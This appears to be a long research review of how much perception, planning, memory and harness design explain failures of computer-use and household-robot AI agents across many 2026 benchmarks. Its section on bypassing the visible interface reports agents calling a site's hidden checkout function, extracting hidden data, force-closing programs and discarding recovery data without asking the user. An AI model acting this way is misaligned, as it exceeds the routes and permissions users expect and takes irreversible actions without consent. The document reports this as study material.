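Clearing up misunderstandings accounts for only part of the gain. Of the 18 instructions that were already clear and explicit, AutoGLM completed five before the rewriting and nine after it. A direct command can also spare the agent some planning.

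Task length explains little of the spread. Rahman and colleagues allow 15 actions, Chen and colleagues allow 20, and both Xue and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues allow 25, yet the shares they report cover the whole range. Raising GPT-4o's limit from 15 to 50 actions on the data-analysis tasks improved its success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%.

GTA1 had a much higher limit of 100 steps but sometimes wasted them. In one task, o3 correctly chose to click a blue "Open" button, but GTA1-7B supplied the wrong coordinates. The agent repeated the step until it reached the limit, and that task accounted for 10% of all its planning steps. Better coordinates would have fixed the click, but a planner that detected the click had no effect and tried the keyboard might also have solved the problem.

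### Single questions and complete runs

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) finds that models fail mainly because they cannot locate things or keep an accurate account of what they see, and rarely because they misunderstand the task. The evidence comes from 1,000 multiple-choice questions about screens, videos, games, robots and spatial planning, not from complete runs.

Two hundred of the questions are about websites and apps. In a typical one, the model sees a screenshot and picks the next action from several choices, which are given partly as coordinates. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, answers 47.0% correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answers 35.5% correctly, although it completes 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified.

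Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers built the test. They kept only about 22% of the candidate questions, rejecting many as too easy. They also included wrong answers that differ from the right one in a small detail, which makes precise grounding more important than it is on most screens. In a live run, an agent can often click slightly off-centre and still hit the button, and it can retry when it sees that a click has failed, whereas a wrong answer to a question is final. But single questions cannot test whether an agent stops too early or forgets a constraint after 200 steps.

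Even the errors on these questions may not be purely visual. With the same screenshots but no extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the web questions drops from 47.0% to 16.0%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Reasoning may help the model extract more from the image or work out which action the task requires.

Memory also affects how well agents do. When Gupta and colleagues removed the record of earlier actions, the average performance of five models fell by about 10% on two sets of web questions.

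### The line between perception and other errors

Some of the disagreement disappears when similar categories are combined. GTA1's 23% consists of runs in which the agent repeated a correct step with wrong coordinates. Xue and colleagues count visual grounding errors (11.9%) and repetitive loops (11.5%) separately, so such a run could fit either category. Together, the two categories make up 23.4% of their failures, close to GTA1's figure. The match is probably partly chance, since loops can have other causes and the GTA1 figure rests on so few runs.

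Their largest categories are knowledge and planning (37%) and premature termination (30.4%). As on OSWorld 2.0, some of the agents that stopped too early may have misread the result. If every loop and every premature stop began with a misreading, perception would account for 53.8% of the failures. Its share could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

ElderBench leaves a similar range for perception's share of failures. When an agent follows its old plan after the screen has changed, Zhan and colleagues classify the failure as planning and state tracking, even though the agent may not have seen the change. If all 21 failures in that category were visual, perception's share would rise from 3% to 37%. Their intent category also includes vague references. A user who says "Add this number to the blacklist" expects the agent to find the number on the screen, so a failure on that request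 could also be visual.

EgoUseBench reports zero perception errors in the runs with written instructions because of how it defines them. Chen and colleagues count only errors that contradict the first-person video, and those runs have no video. They would put an agent's misreading of a web page in another category.

In those runs, 74 of the 82 labelled failures are "linking" errors, meaning that the agent chose an item that conflicts with the request or rejected a suitable one. Grounding's share could be given as 90% if the term is defined broadly enough to include choosing the wrong product, which is quite different from missing a button by a few pixels. The agents could also read the page as text through the accessibility tree. Many of these errors probably come from comparing the listing with the request carelessly, which sharper vision would not fix.

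### Experiments that change one component

Rahman and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the planner but used Jedi-7B, a model trained for grounding, to locate controls. With only screenshots as input, the success rate fell from 19.3% to 0.7%, and to zero with the smaller Jedi-3B.

The experiment did not test what accurate grounding would add, so better grounding could still be useful. The annotators still blamed grounding for 82% of the combined agent's failures, and 98% of its runs used up all 15 actions. Either the specialist located controls less well than GPT-4o did, or the two models worked badly together.

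Chen and colleagues replaced visual input with text. In one setting, agents had to work out what the user wanted from video that kept arriving during the task. In another, they received the final requirements in writing. Average success across six models was 63.4% with the video and 86.1% with the text. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, rose from 87.0% to 94.0%, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, rose from 39.0% to 77.5%.

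Perception accounts for only part of that gain, because the written version also resolves ambiguous requests and includes any changes the user makes along the way. Chen and colleagues attribute 33 of 260 labelled failures (13%) in the video runs of four models to perception. Far more involve losing track of what the user wants or choosing the wrong item.

A narrower experiment comes closer to isolating perception. Chen and colleagues tested three agents on 30 tasks in which new video could affect an earlier choice. In one condition, they alerted the agents that the scene had changed; in another, they also gave them a verified description of the scene. Adding the description raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 15 successes to 17 and Kimi from 8 to 9, while Terra stayed at 26.

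Even with an accurate description, Kimi still failed 21 tasks. The description sometimes misled DeepSeek into choosing a newly visible object instead of the one the user had asked for. These results concern physical scenes, and 30 tasks are too few to measure a small effect. They are still consistent with the failure labels, in which perception accounts for a low share of the failures in these runs.

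Xue and colleagues made the screen less familiar by changing the software version, operating system or screen resolution while keeping the tasks the same. Success fell by up to 51% in relative terms. A new version may also move a command to another menu, so the drop reflects both perception and knowledge of the program.

Their training results also hint that perception matters more than the 11.9% figure suggests. As agents learned to use particular programs, the first layer of the vision component changed much more than its deeper layers. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that low-level perception had to adapt. They analysed failures after training, so their count excludes any grounding errors that training had fixed.

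### Evidence on the strongest agents

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest agent in the data-analysis study, completed 57% of the tasks. Grounding errors caused it to fail about 14 tasks in 100, so perfect grounding could raise its success rate to 71% at most. The people who attempted the same tasks completed 85%, so perfect grounding would close at most about half the gap to human performance. Code errors caused more of the model's failures than grounding errors did.

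GPT-6.1 Terra is much newer, but it had very few failures to study. It failed 12 of the 200 web tasks with written instructions, and Chen and colleagues could assign a cause to only four. In two, the model chose the wrong item, and in the other two it made an error carrying out its choice. With live video, it failed 26 tasks. They labelled 14 of those failures, including nine as errors about what the user wanted and two as perception errors. The unlabelled failures could easily change these proportions.

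For strong agents on short tasks, grounding errors appear to cause a minority of failures, at least when the agent can read the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. This is consistent with recent gains on OSWorld 2.0, where better grounding seems to have played a small role. The agents may still misread the screen in other ways, since categories such as intent, linking and premature termination can include failures caused by misreadings.

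None of the five studies analyses the failures of a leading 2026 model working from screenshots alone over hundreds of steps, and none measures how much such an agent's success rises when it is given a complete and correct account of the screen. Until a study does so, 14 points remains an upper estimate for one model on one set of tasks.

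## Agents given text or code access instead of images

Most of what a computer displays also exists inside the machine as text. An agent that reads the text directly does not have to recognise a figure in a picture or work out where a button is. Comparing it with an agent that works from screenshots gives a rough estimate of how many failures poor vision causes. If most failures remain with text access, something other than vision is probably the main limit.

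### The substitutes and what they leave out

| Substitute | What the agent gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Names, values and states of the controls on the screen | Custom-drawn content and anything the application does not list |
| Page source | The text, structure and scripts of a web page | How the page looks once the browser has drawn it |
| Application interface | Ready-made commands, such as replacing text in a document | Functions that have no command, and any view of the result |
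| Command line | Output, error messages and a code for success or failure | State that exists only in an open window |
| Direct file editing | The full contents of a saved file | Unsaved changes, and the checks an application makes on its own files |

The accessibility tree is the closest substitute for looking at the screen, but it has gaps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Computer Use* that each application determines what the tree lists. Rows far down a long table may be missing until someone scrolls to them. Two controls can share a name. A control can also disappear and return as a new object, so an agent may act on an outdated entry. When the system reports that it has pressed a button, this doesn't establish that the press had any effect.

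The command line gives an agent clearer feedback than a graphical interface does. The hybrid agent in *CUA-Master* (2026) receives a screenshot after each mouse or keyboard action, but after each shell command it receives the output, errors and status as text. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls status codes unambiguous signals of success or failure, but adds that shell commands have larger consequences and are harder to undo.

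Even clear text output can mislead an agent. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Screenshots or Tools?* that a find-and-replace command may report success after replacing nothing. An agent that then skips the next screenshot misses the only visual evidence of the failure.

An agent can work without a mouse and still see the screen. *HybridCUA* (2026) includes a screenshot at every step even in runs restricted to the command line. Such a restriction therefore tests the agent's way of acting rather than its perception.

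### Removing one channel at a time

Wang and colleagues built an interface with three channels: code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard. They ran GPT-5.4 on 361 OSWorld tasks, three times per condition, and removed one channel at a time but always kept code available.

| Channels available besides code | Mean score | Range over three runs | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
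| Accessibility tree and screenshots | 65.6% | 65.0% to 66.2% | 28.6 |
| Accessibility tree only | 66.1% | 64.7% to 67.9% | 32.2 |
| Screenshots only | 62.8% | 62.3% to 63.5% | 33.3 |

Removing the screenshots did not measurably change the score, but the agent needed 12% more steps. Removing the accessibility tree lowered the score in every run. With the tree alone, the agent scored 3.3 points higher than with screenshots alone, a difference of about 12 tasks. The screenshot agent fell 37 points short of a full score, so switching to text recovered about a tenth of the shortfall.

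The 3.3-point difference probably understates the effect of weak vision, because the screenshot agent could already avoid much of the screen work by writing code. Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the screen work in another 30%. In one task, the agent must fill the blank cells in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. It has to find out which file is open, but a short script can do the rest. If the whole difference came from the remaining 55% of tasks, it would be six points on those tasks.

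Neither removal was complete. An agent with a shell could in principle capture the screen or query the accessibility system through a script. The agent given the tree could also send several actions in one call, wait for a checkbox to change, and receive a list of what had changed, so some of the gain may come from better feedback rather than easier reading.

Still, an agent with an exact list of controls and full use of code failed about a third of these short tasks. Epoch AI judges that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so some of those failures were unavoidable. Others may involve pictures that the list does not describe.

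The share of OSWorld tasks that need an image is hard to determine, but it is probably below 26%. Fan and colleagues reach that figure by counting 79 of 309 tasks that no text command in their collection can handle, which they describe as requiring pixels. Their examples include CAPTCHAs, slide recolouring and browser-heavy tasks, but a script can recolour a slide without an image. GPT-5.4 also scored 66% without screenshots. If 26% of tasks were impossible without an image, it would have had to succeed on about nine in ten of the others, which seems unlikely.

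### Longer tasks

Text and code access may help more on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks take hours instead of minutes. An agent called StateAct reads the state of programs directly where it can and hands visual work to a second agent. Wang and colleagues list StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 at a 61.6% partial score, with 26.9% of tasks fully completed. The same model scored 54.8% and 20.6% using screenshots on the same June release. StateAct completed about seven more of the 108 tasks and cost roughly $8 per task instead of $72.

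The gain is smaller for Claude Opus 5. With all three of Wang and colleagues' channels, it completed 35.2% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 72.1%, compared with 31.4% and 68.3% in the official screenshot-based run. Chance or a difference in set-up could explain these 3.8-point gaps, since Snorkel AI's two partial scores for this model differ by more than nine points.

Both agents left at least 64% of the tasks unfinished, although they could read files and program state as text. Misread buttons don't easily explain these failures, but weak vision may still have contributed, because Yuan and colleagues label 45 of the 108 tasks as requiring visual or spatial precision. An accessibility tree doesn't show where a spider is in a video, for example, and giving an agent text access doesn't test how it would do on such a task if it could see well.

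The systems with text access in these comparisons also differ from the others in more than their input. StateAct divides the work between two agents, which may help with planning and memory. CoAct-1, an earlier hybrid system, divides work in a similar way, with a coordinator that assigns each subtask either to a programmer agent or to an operator agent that uses the screen.

### Text commands that agents do not use

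An agent given text commands will not necessarily use them. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 309 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a variant of the OSWorld benchmark that adds ready-made commands through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. The commands raised the score of the version that reasons before acting from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the score of the version that does not from 25.4% to 19.5%. Both changes are larger than the researchers would expect from variation between runs.

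The reasoning version called a command on only 55 tasks, 24% of the tasks that had a suitable one. In the media player VLC, commands could help with 16 of 17 tasks, but neither version called one. Low use extends beyond small models. Fan and colleagues cite a finding from the OSWorld-MCP benchmark that even strong models used commands on only 36.3% of tasks.

The scores by application suggest that much of the effect did not come from replacing vision. In four applications, neither version called any commands, but their scores still changed. In VLC, for example, the reasoning version rose from 24.7% to 40.0%. These four applications account for nearly half of the reasoning version's overall gain and about half of the other version's loss. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. A long list of commands in the prompt can evidently change how a model behaves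 even when it calls none of them.

Commands did not reliably help when the model used them. In the word processor, the reasoning version called them on 52% of tasks, and its score fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. Some calls had the wrong settings, and the model may also have used commands on the harder tasks. Further training raised the use of spreadsheet commands from 3% to 33% without improving accuracy on new tasks. The model had learned to call the commands but not to use them well, a problem that better vision would not fix.

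In another experiment, with a small model, Fan and colleagues removed the screenshot after each successful command and kept two recent images in memory instead of four. This initially lowered the reasoning version's score by 3.9 points. After training under the same restriction, the agent scored 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for an agent that kept the images, and used about half as much input.

### The same channels in a different harness

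WeaveBench has 114 long tasks that mix screen work with code, in areas from document editing to games. Agents can keep both kinds of access while only the harness changes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists official results for Claude Opus 4.7 in four harnesses. The model passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex CLI, where it passed 35.1%, than in Claude Code, where it passed 14.9%. These gaps of 20 to 28 points are much larger than the three-point gap between text and screenshots in the test with GPT-5.4.

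Ma and colleagues then changed how the agent tracks its task. In their system, a manager keeps a written record of requirements, finished work and known facts. The manager gives one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with an empty memory and works through either the screen or the command line. An auditor inspects the result but cannot change it, and facts enter the record as complete only after the auditor confirms them. All three roles use the same model.

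With this arrangement, Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench. The gain equals 60% of its earlier failures, and the underlying model saw no better than before. The largest improvement was in design tasks, from 20% to 80%, where one might expect vision to matter most. (Both runs gave the agent administrator rights, which the official runs did not, so neither score is comparable with those for Claude and GPT-5.5.)

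Some of this gain may still come from better perception. The auditor gets a summary of the executor's actions, but not its full record or reasoning, and looks at the screen or files again itself, so it can catch a misreading. The experiment does not separate the effect of this second look from the effect of a reliable record, but it does show that a large share of failures can disappear without a better vision model.

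Results on OSWorld 2.0 support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks (8.3%), compared with three (2.8%) in the official run. The official run used a different set of tools, so command-line access may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.0% to 34.3% on a small subset, a gain of about five tasks.

### How agents choose between screen and code

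Models with the same options divide their effort very differently. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, API calls and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% on these and another 37% on using the screen. MiniMax M3 used 24% on retries and changes of approach that led nowhere, and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues regard this switching as a failure in itself, though a weak model may also switch approaches because nothing it tries works.

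In these tests, GPT-5.5 had fewer than half as many runs with visual grounding problems as Opus 4.7, yet the two models completed almost the same number of tasks (14 and 15) and had the same mean score (0.495). If visual problems had been the main cause of failure, GPT-5.5 should have done better, unless it was weaker in other ways or avoiding the screen hurt its performance. There is evidence that avoiding the screen did hurt its performance.

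Newer models differ just as much in which channels they use. Wang and colleagues gave four models their three-channel interface on the original OSWorld. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94%. Claude scored higher, 71.6% to 65.6%, so a preference for images does not indicate a weak agent. On more than half of the tasks, though, Claude used neither screenshots nor the mouse and relied mostly on code.

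Models also combine images and text within a task. In the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility tree, but the tree did not show the new value. The agent took a screenshot, saw that the text was there, and pressed OK through the tree. On about 30% of the tasks where they used the screen tool, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used images only to observe and acted through text.

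### The overwritten workbook

Agents work well through text or code instead of the screen when a file contains everything that matters and the user cares only about its contents. This approach can damage the result when the application adds its own structure or rules.

In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task (Task 035), the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook. A modern spreadsheet file is a compressed bundle of XML, a text format that describes every cell. GPT-5.5 edited the XML directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. Claude Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible spreadsheet and kept its structure intact, but missed an approval in the chat.

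The contents of the row were available to GPT-5.5 as text, so poor vision does not explain its mistake. More likely, the agent misunderstood the structure it was editing or did not check the result. Someone typing into the open spreadsheet would have seen that the row was occupied. Working in the visible program therefore gives some protection against planning and checking errors, which an agent loses when it edits the file directly.

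GPT-5.5 made a related mistake in a presentation task (Task 058). A video tutorial showed how to create an animated transition from editable objects. The agent identified the effects correctly but produced a series of finished images. They might look right during playback, but the user could not edit them like the objects in the tutorial.

### Bypassing the visible interface

Yuan and colleagues also counted how often agents went around the interface in ways the researchers consider unsafe. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of runs and extracted hidden application data in about 14%.

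In the hotel booking task (Task 052), GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up and with buttons that did not respond. By step 53 it was searching the site's scripts for the hotel's name. It later found the internal function that opens the checkout page and called it with the browser's logged-in session. Finally, it typed in a checkout URL that already contained the hotel, room and price. This completed the task, but by a route the site does not offer to its users.

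The 33% covers 27 of GPT-5.5's runs and 45 of Opus 4.7's, although Opus relies less on code, so it does not measure how often agents avoid looking at the screen. Opus changed system settings in 35 of its runs, which may have nothing to do with vision. GPT-5.5 forced programs to close in 11 runs and Opus did so in 12, with some overlap between categories. In one of these runs, GPT-5.5 repeatedly shut down LibreOffice during a presentation task and then discarded the recovery data without asking the user. Agents called hidden functions or directly changed internal data, the closest substitutes for using the screen, in at most 16 of the 216 runs.

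### Two games

Games make it easier to separate seeing from other skills, because they usually give the agent little information to remember. OSWorld 2.0 includes the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, in which a running dinosaur must avoid obstacles (Task 068). An agent that takes a screenshot, thinks and then presses a key will usually be too late. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script into the page that scanned the game's pixels and pressed the keys.

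The task still required vision, but the agent gave that job to a simple program that could recognise an obstacle and react much faster than the model. Yuan and colleagues therefore mark the run as "untested" for the ability to cope with a moving screen. Of the six tasks with continuous movement, GPT-5.5 completed three and Opus 4.7 completed two. GPT-5.5's successes appear to include both the dinosaur game and the hotel booking, so its higher count is weak evidence of how well it follows movement.

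GPT-5.5 also failed another game, a puzzle that requires dragging pieces into place (Task 048). It reached the puzzle and repeatedly tried to move the pieces, but Yuan and colleagues found both its visual search and its spatial manipulation unreliable. Giving the agent a text list of the pieces and their positions would help distinguish the two problems. If it still failed with that list, the difficulty would be in planning or carrying out the moves.

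### Speed and precision

Code access changes how an agent acts as well as what it has to perceive. If each step carries a 1% risk of a fatal error, using scripts to cut a job from 318 steps to 80 would raise the chance of success from 4% to 45%, even if the agent's vision and its risk per step stayed the same. A script can also set an exact value, while a mouse drag might be slightly off. A large gain from code access could therefore come from shorter runs or more exact actions rather than from a lighter demand on perception.

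When an agent does no better with text, the reason is also unclear. Vision may not have been its main problem, the text may omit what it needs, or the agent may use the text badly. *OS-Helix* (2026) addresses the last possibility by training one model to use the screen and code together, as two ways of changing the same state, instead of adding a shell to a model trained for the screen.

A cleaner test would change what the agent observes but keep its actions the same. Wang and colleagues describe a condition in the original OSWorld that came close to this. The harness used the accessibility tree to label the controls, the model chose a label, and the harness converted it into coordinates for an ordinary click. The agent did not have to work out where to click, but it still had to operate the program step by step, like an agent using only screenshots.

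## Simulated household robots given perfect perception

Simulated homes are well suited to oracle substitution because the simulator already stores the true position and state of every object. Researchers can give that information to a robot's planner without any human labelling and keep the rest of the system unchanged.

### True and flawed object lists

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. At each step, the agent receives a list of the objects in view, with each one's identifier and state. One model call updates a written summary of progress and picks a room to go to. A second call picks one of 21 actions, such as opening a door or picking something up. The agent has 60 steps to finish the task.

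In most of the experiments the list is accurate, but Lim and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 three kinds of flawed list on a subset of 45 tasks.

| List of visible objects | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| True and complete | 74.0% | 26.6 |
| 20% of objects dropped at random | 72.0% | 26.6 |
| 40% of objects dropped at random | 64.0% | 31.0 |
| Object types named by a vision-language model | 62.0% | 34.0 |

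Random omissions do fairly little damage because the agent usually gets another chance. If the program drops objects independently at each step, an object with a 40% chance of vanishing will be missing from three consecutive lists only 6% of the time. But a vision-language model that fails to recognise a refrigerator will often fail again from the next position. The agent can act only on objects in the current list, so it cannot open the refrigerator even when standing in front of it, and it may leave to search another room. Lim and colleagues add that the model tended to miss objects the task depended on.

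This explanation is plausible, but the scores provide little evidence for or against it. They are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 runs better than 45. If there were 50, the model's lists led to one fewer successful run than lists with 40% of objects randomly dropped, and six fewer than true lists. Lim and colleagues also do not report what share of the objects the model missed. If it missed far fewer than 40%, each miss did more harm than a random one.

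The vision-language model also had an easier task than a robot would. It only had to name object types, and the program supplied the identifiers, so it never had to tell one lamp from another. The agent also always had an accurate inventory of every room. A robot that had to do all of this from images would probably lose more than 12 points.

The agent failed in 38% of runs with the model's lists and still failed in 26% with true lists, so perfect perception would prevent about a third of its failures. People failed 8% of the time on the same subset.

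Results on all 300 tasks suggest that the other failures come partly from vague requests and longer tasks. With true lists, GPT-5.2 completed 91.7% of the tasks with explicit instructions, 80.0% of the longer tasks and 72.2% of the vague requests. In one vague request the user says "I'm tired", and an agent that goes to the sofa instead of the bed fails. Some people would accept the sofa, so the benchmark's strictness may explain some of the failures on vague requests. On longer tasks, agents often finish the first parts and then lose track of the rest. With true lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82.2% of the longer tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 20.0%.

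Memory had a larger effect than the flawed lists. When Lim and colleagues removed the written summary of progress, success on the subset fell from 74% to 38%. The two losses are not directly comparable, because this experiment removed the summary entirely, while the vision-language model still supplied a usable list.

### How the choice of planner changes the answer

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent whose remaining failures come almost entirely from perception and exploration. In the first of the agent's two phases, a vision-language model explores the home and records the facts the task needs, such as which container holds the apple. The software accepts an object's location only if several viewpoints support it or the robot has successfully handled the object.

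In the second phase, the agent plans every action from this written state without looking at the scene again. It uses a symbolic planner, a program with explicit rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. One rule might be that a robot cannot take an apple out of a closed refrigerator. A language model proposes actions, the rules block impossible ones, and a search compares the outcomes of the possible sequences.

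Albinhassan and colleagues then kept the written state the same and changed only the planner. The next table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-27B on the benchmarks VirtualHome (200 tasks) and ALFWorld (134 tasks).

| Planner | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Rules without search | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search without rules | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

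With rules and search, the agent failed six ALFWorld tasks, all because it had not acquired the right state. Typically it overlooked something small, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. With free reasoning, the same model failed about 110 tasks from the same written states. At most six of those failures can be due to a wrong state, because the other states were good enough for the better planner. Switching from free reasoning to rules and search therefore raises the share of failures caused by a wrong state from at most about 5% to 100%, although the agent sees equally well in both cases. Perfect perception would add only 4.5 points to the success rate with rules and search.

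Some of those six failures may also come from looking in the wrong place rather than from misreading an image. Albinhassan and colleagues put both kinds of error in the same category.

The symbolic planner had considerable help. It received its goal from the benchmark's formal description of the task, whereas GPT-5.2 in PRISM had to work out what "I'm tired" meant. The planner also had rules that matched the simulator, and nobody could write a complete set of such rules for a real home.

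The free reasoner, by contrast, was handicapped by having to write the whole plan without seeing the result of any action. The same model completed 16.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it planned this way from the written state, and 26.9% when it chose one action at a time from images. The benefit of feedback apparently outweighed the difficulty of reading the images.

ALFWorld also has a text version, which gives the agent perfect perception by replacing images with written descriptions. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3 model solved 61% of the 134 text tasks with ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and acting. The same model solved 97% when the software organised its observations into a graph.

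Organising perceptual evidence better can help more than correcting it. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) tests a smart-home agent that uses separate tools to locate people and sounds. Replacing the tools' output with the correct answers raised goal accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%. A system that kept the imperfect tools but organised their evidence better reached 54.1%.

A planner can also allow for the possibility that perception is wrong. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a simulated household robot that plans for several possible readings of a scene rather than just one. On simple tasks, it succeeded 2.2 times as often as a planner that used a single reading, and on medium tasks, 2.7 times as often. Some failures that look like perception errors can therefore be avoided without better vision.

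### Seeing each view and combining the views

A robot rarely sees everything it needs from one position, so it has to combine several views. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan et al., 2026) separates this skill from reading each image. It uses photographs of stacked blocks instead of simulated homes. Each problem shows the starting and goal arrangements, each from the front and the side, and the model must find moves that turn the first arrangement into the second.

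In the hardest set of six-block problems, a single photograph can be ambiguous. A blue block may seem to rest on a red one when it actually rests on a purple block hidden behind the red one. The model has to use the other photograph to decide. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work:

| Model | Model does everything | Model combines the views, program plans | Model describes each view, program does the rest |
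|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 73% | 71% | 100% |

The program treats each report that one block rests on another as a claim with a weight of 2m + kB, where m is the number of views that support the claim and k is how many of its two blocks have no conflicting reports about their neighbours. B is larger than all the 2m terms added together, so a claim involving a block without conflicting reports outweighs any number of claims involving none. The program then looks for the arrangement that satisfies the greatest total weight of claims without putting two blocks in the same place.

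The models' descriptions of the two views conflicted on 31% of block placements, and one of the two descriptions was always right. When Gemma and Qwen had to combine the views themselves, they picked the right description only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than guessing. Gemini picked the right one 91% to 93% of the time. Each problem contains an average of 3.7 conflicts, and one wrong choice can ruin the plan. At 92% accuracy per conflict, a model would resolve every conflict in an average problem about 73% of the time, which is close to Gemini's actual success rates.

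These failures leave the model with a wrong understanding of the scene, so they are perception failures in a broad sense. But describing each photograph more accurately would not fix them, because the models already described each one well enough for the program to solve nearly every problem.

In crowded scenes, the bottleneck is instead how much of the scene the model describes. With 100 blocks, the placements recovered from Gemma's descriptions were 92.3% correct but covered only 9.7% of the scene, and Gemma solved no problems. Gemini's descriptions covered 98.9% of the scene, and it solved 84% of the problems. Some of Gemma's difficulty may come from image resolution, since each block takes up fewer pixels and the model must read a number on it. Each of the larger problem sets pairs only 11 arrangements, so one awkward arrangement could spoil 20 of the 110 problems.

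All three methods received a complete list of the blocks. A household robot has to find out which objects are present, and nobody has shown that the program's rules for stacks would work in a cluttered cupboard.

### HomeRobot and a larger test

In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) compared true and detected object masks. A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object, so it gives the robot the object's location in the image as well as its identity. The robot had to find a named object in a simulated home, pick it up and put it on another piece of furniture.

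An agent that had learned its skills by trial and error completed 14.8% of the tasks with true masks, but only 0.4% with masks from Detic, an object detector. An agent that followed hand-written rules fell from 5.1% to 0.4%. Flawed masks eliminated almost every success, but even with true masks the better agent failed 85% of the tasks. Both agents had trouble moving through tight rooms and placing objects.

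The comparison probably overstates the unavoidable harm from detection errors. The learned agent's skills were trained only on true masks, so it had no practice with mistakes. The rule-based agent combined its detections on a map, and its rate of finding the object fell from 54.1% to 28.7%, a smaller drop than the learned agent's, from 66.6% to 21.7%. In a real apartment, both agents found the object in 70% of trials using the same detector. The apartment may have been easier to search, or the detector may have struggled with simulated images.

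Teams in a later competition had similar trouble. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that every skill got much worse when one team replaced true masks with detected ones. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, by that team (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024), describes improvements to the masks, the placing skill and the overall procedure. Together they raised the success rate sevenfold, but only by 2.4 percentage points.

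*PARTNR* (2024) has a much larger sample of 1,000 test tasks, in which a robot and a simulated person tidy a house together. Its planner, Llama 3.1-70B, is now old. It reads a text map of the rooms, furniture and objects. With a true map and flawless movement skills, the pair completed 73% of the tasks. This fell to 57% with learned movement skills, and to 30% when the map was also built from camera and depth images.

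Typical errors on the map included labeling a shelf as a table or putting a table in the wrong room. The planner could not check the images to correct these errors. Perception errors lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points and movement errors by 16, but the split might have been different if the researchers had introduced the flawed map first. Another 27% of tasks failed even with an accurate map and perfect movement. An expert program with full knowledge of the task still failed 16% of tasks, so language-model planning explains only part of that 27%.

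The next table compares the substitution results. The last column shows how many of the successes with true perception disappear when the agent uses imperfect perception.

| Test | Imperfect perception | True perception | Gain in points | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yenamandra and colleagues, learned agent | 0.4% | 14.8% | 14.4 | 97% |
| Yenamandra and colleagues, rule-based agent | 0.4% | 5.1% | 4.7 | 92% |
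| *PARTNR*, learned movement | 30% | 57% | 27 | 47% |
| Lim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 62% | 74% | 12 | 16% |
| *OmniSmartHome*, goal accuracy | 47.1% | 51.1% | 4.0 | 8% |

The learned agent in HomeRobot lost nearly all its successes when it used flawed masks instead of true ones. Yet true masks added only about half as many points as a true map did in PARTNR, because the rest of the HomeRobot system failed too often for better perception to help more. The falling losses in the last column do not establish that perception has improved since 2023, because each test replaced something different. HomeRobot's agents needed accurate masks to guide their movements, while the vision-language model in PRISM only had to name objects.

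### Simplified perception and movement

An object list contains much less than a robot needs to see. For example, it may record that a cup is on the table but not the angle of the handle or the space around it. The agent in PRISM does not need those details, because a single command takes it to a visible object and it can pick up anything suitable within 1.5 metres. HomeRobot's simulator does not model the grip either.

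These simplifications can bias the estimated gain from perfect perception in either direction. A robot that never drops anything completes more tasks once it has seen the scene correctly, which makes the gain larger. But it also never has to judge where to grip a cup, so the estimate leaves out the gain from fixing perception errors that would spoil the grasp.

BEHAVIOR is a benchmark of long household tasks that physically simulates how a two-armed robot moves. In the standard track of its 2025 competition, Stanford let entrants use colour and depth images along with each object's outline from the simulator, which could do some of the perception work for them. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), still scored only 26% across 50 tasks, including partial credit.

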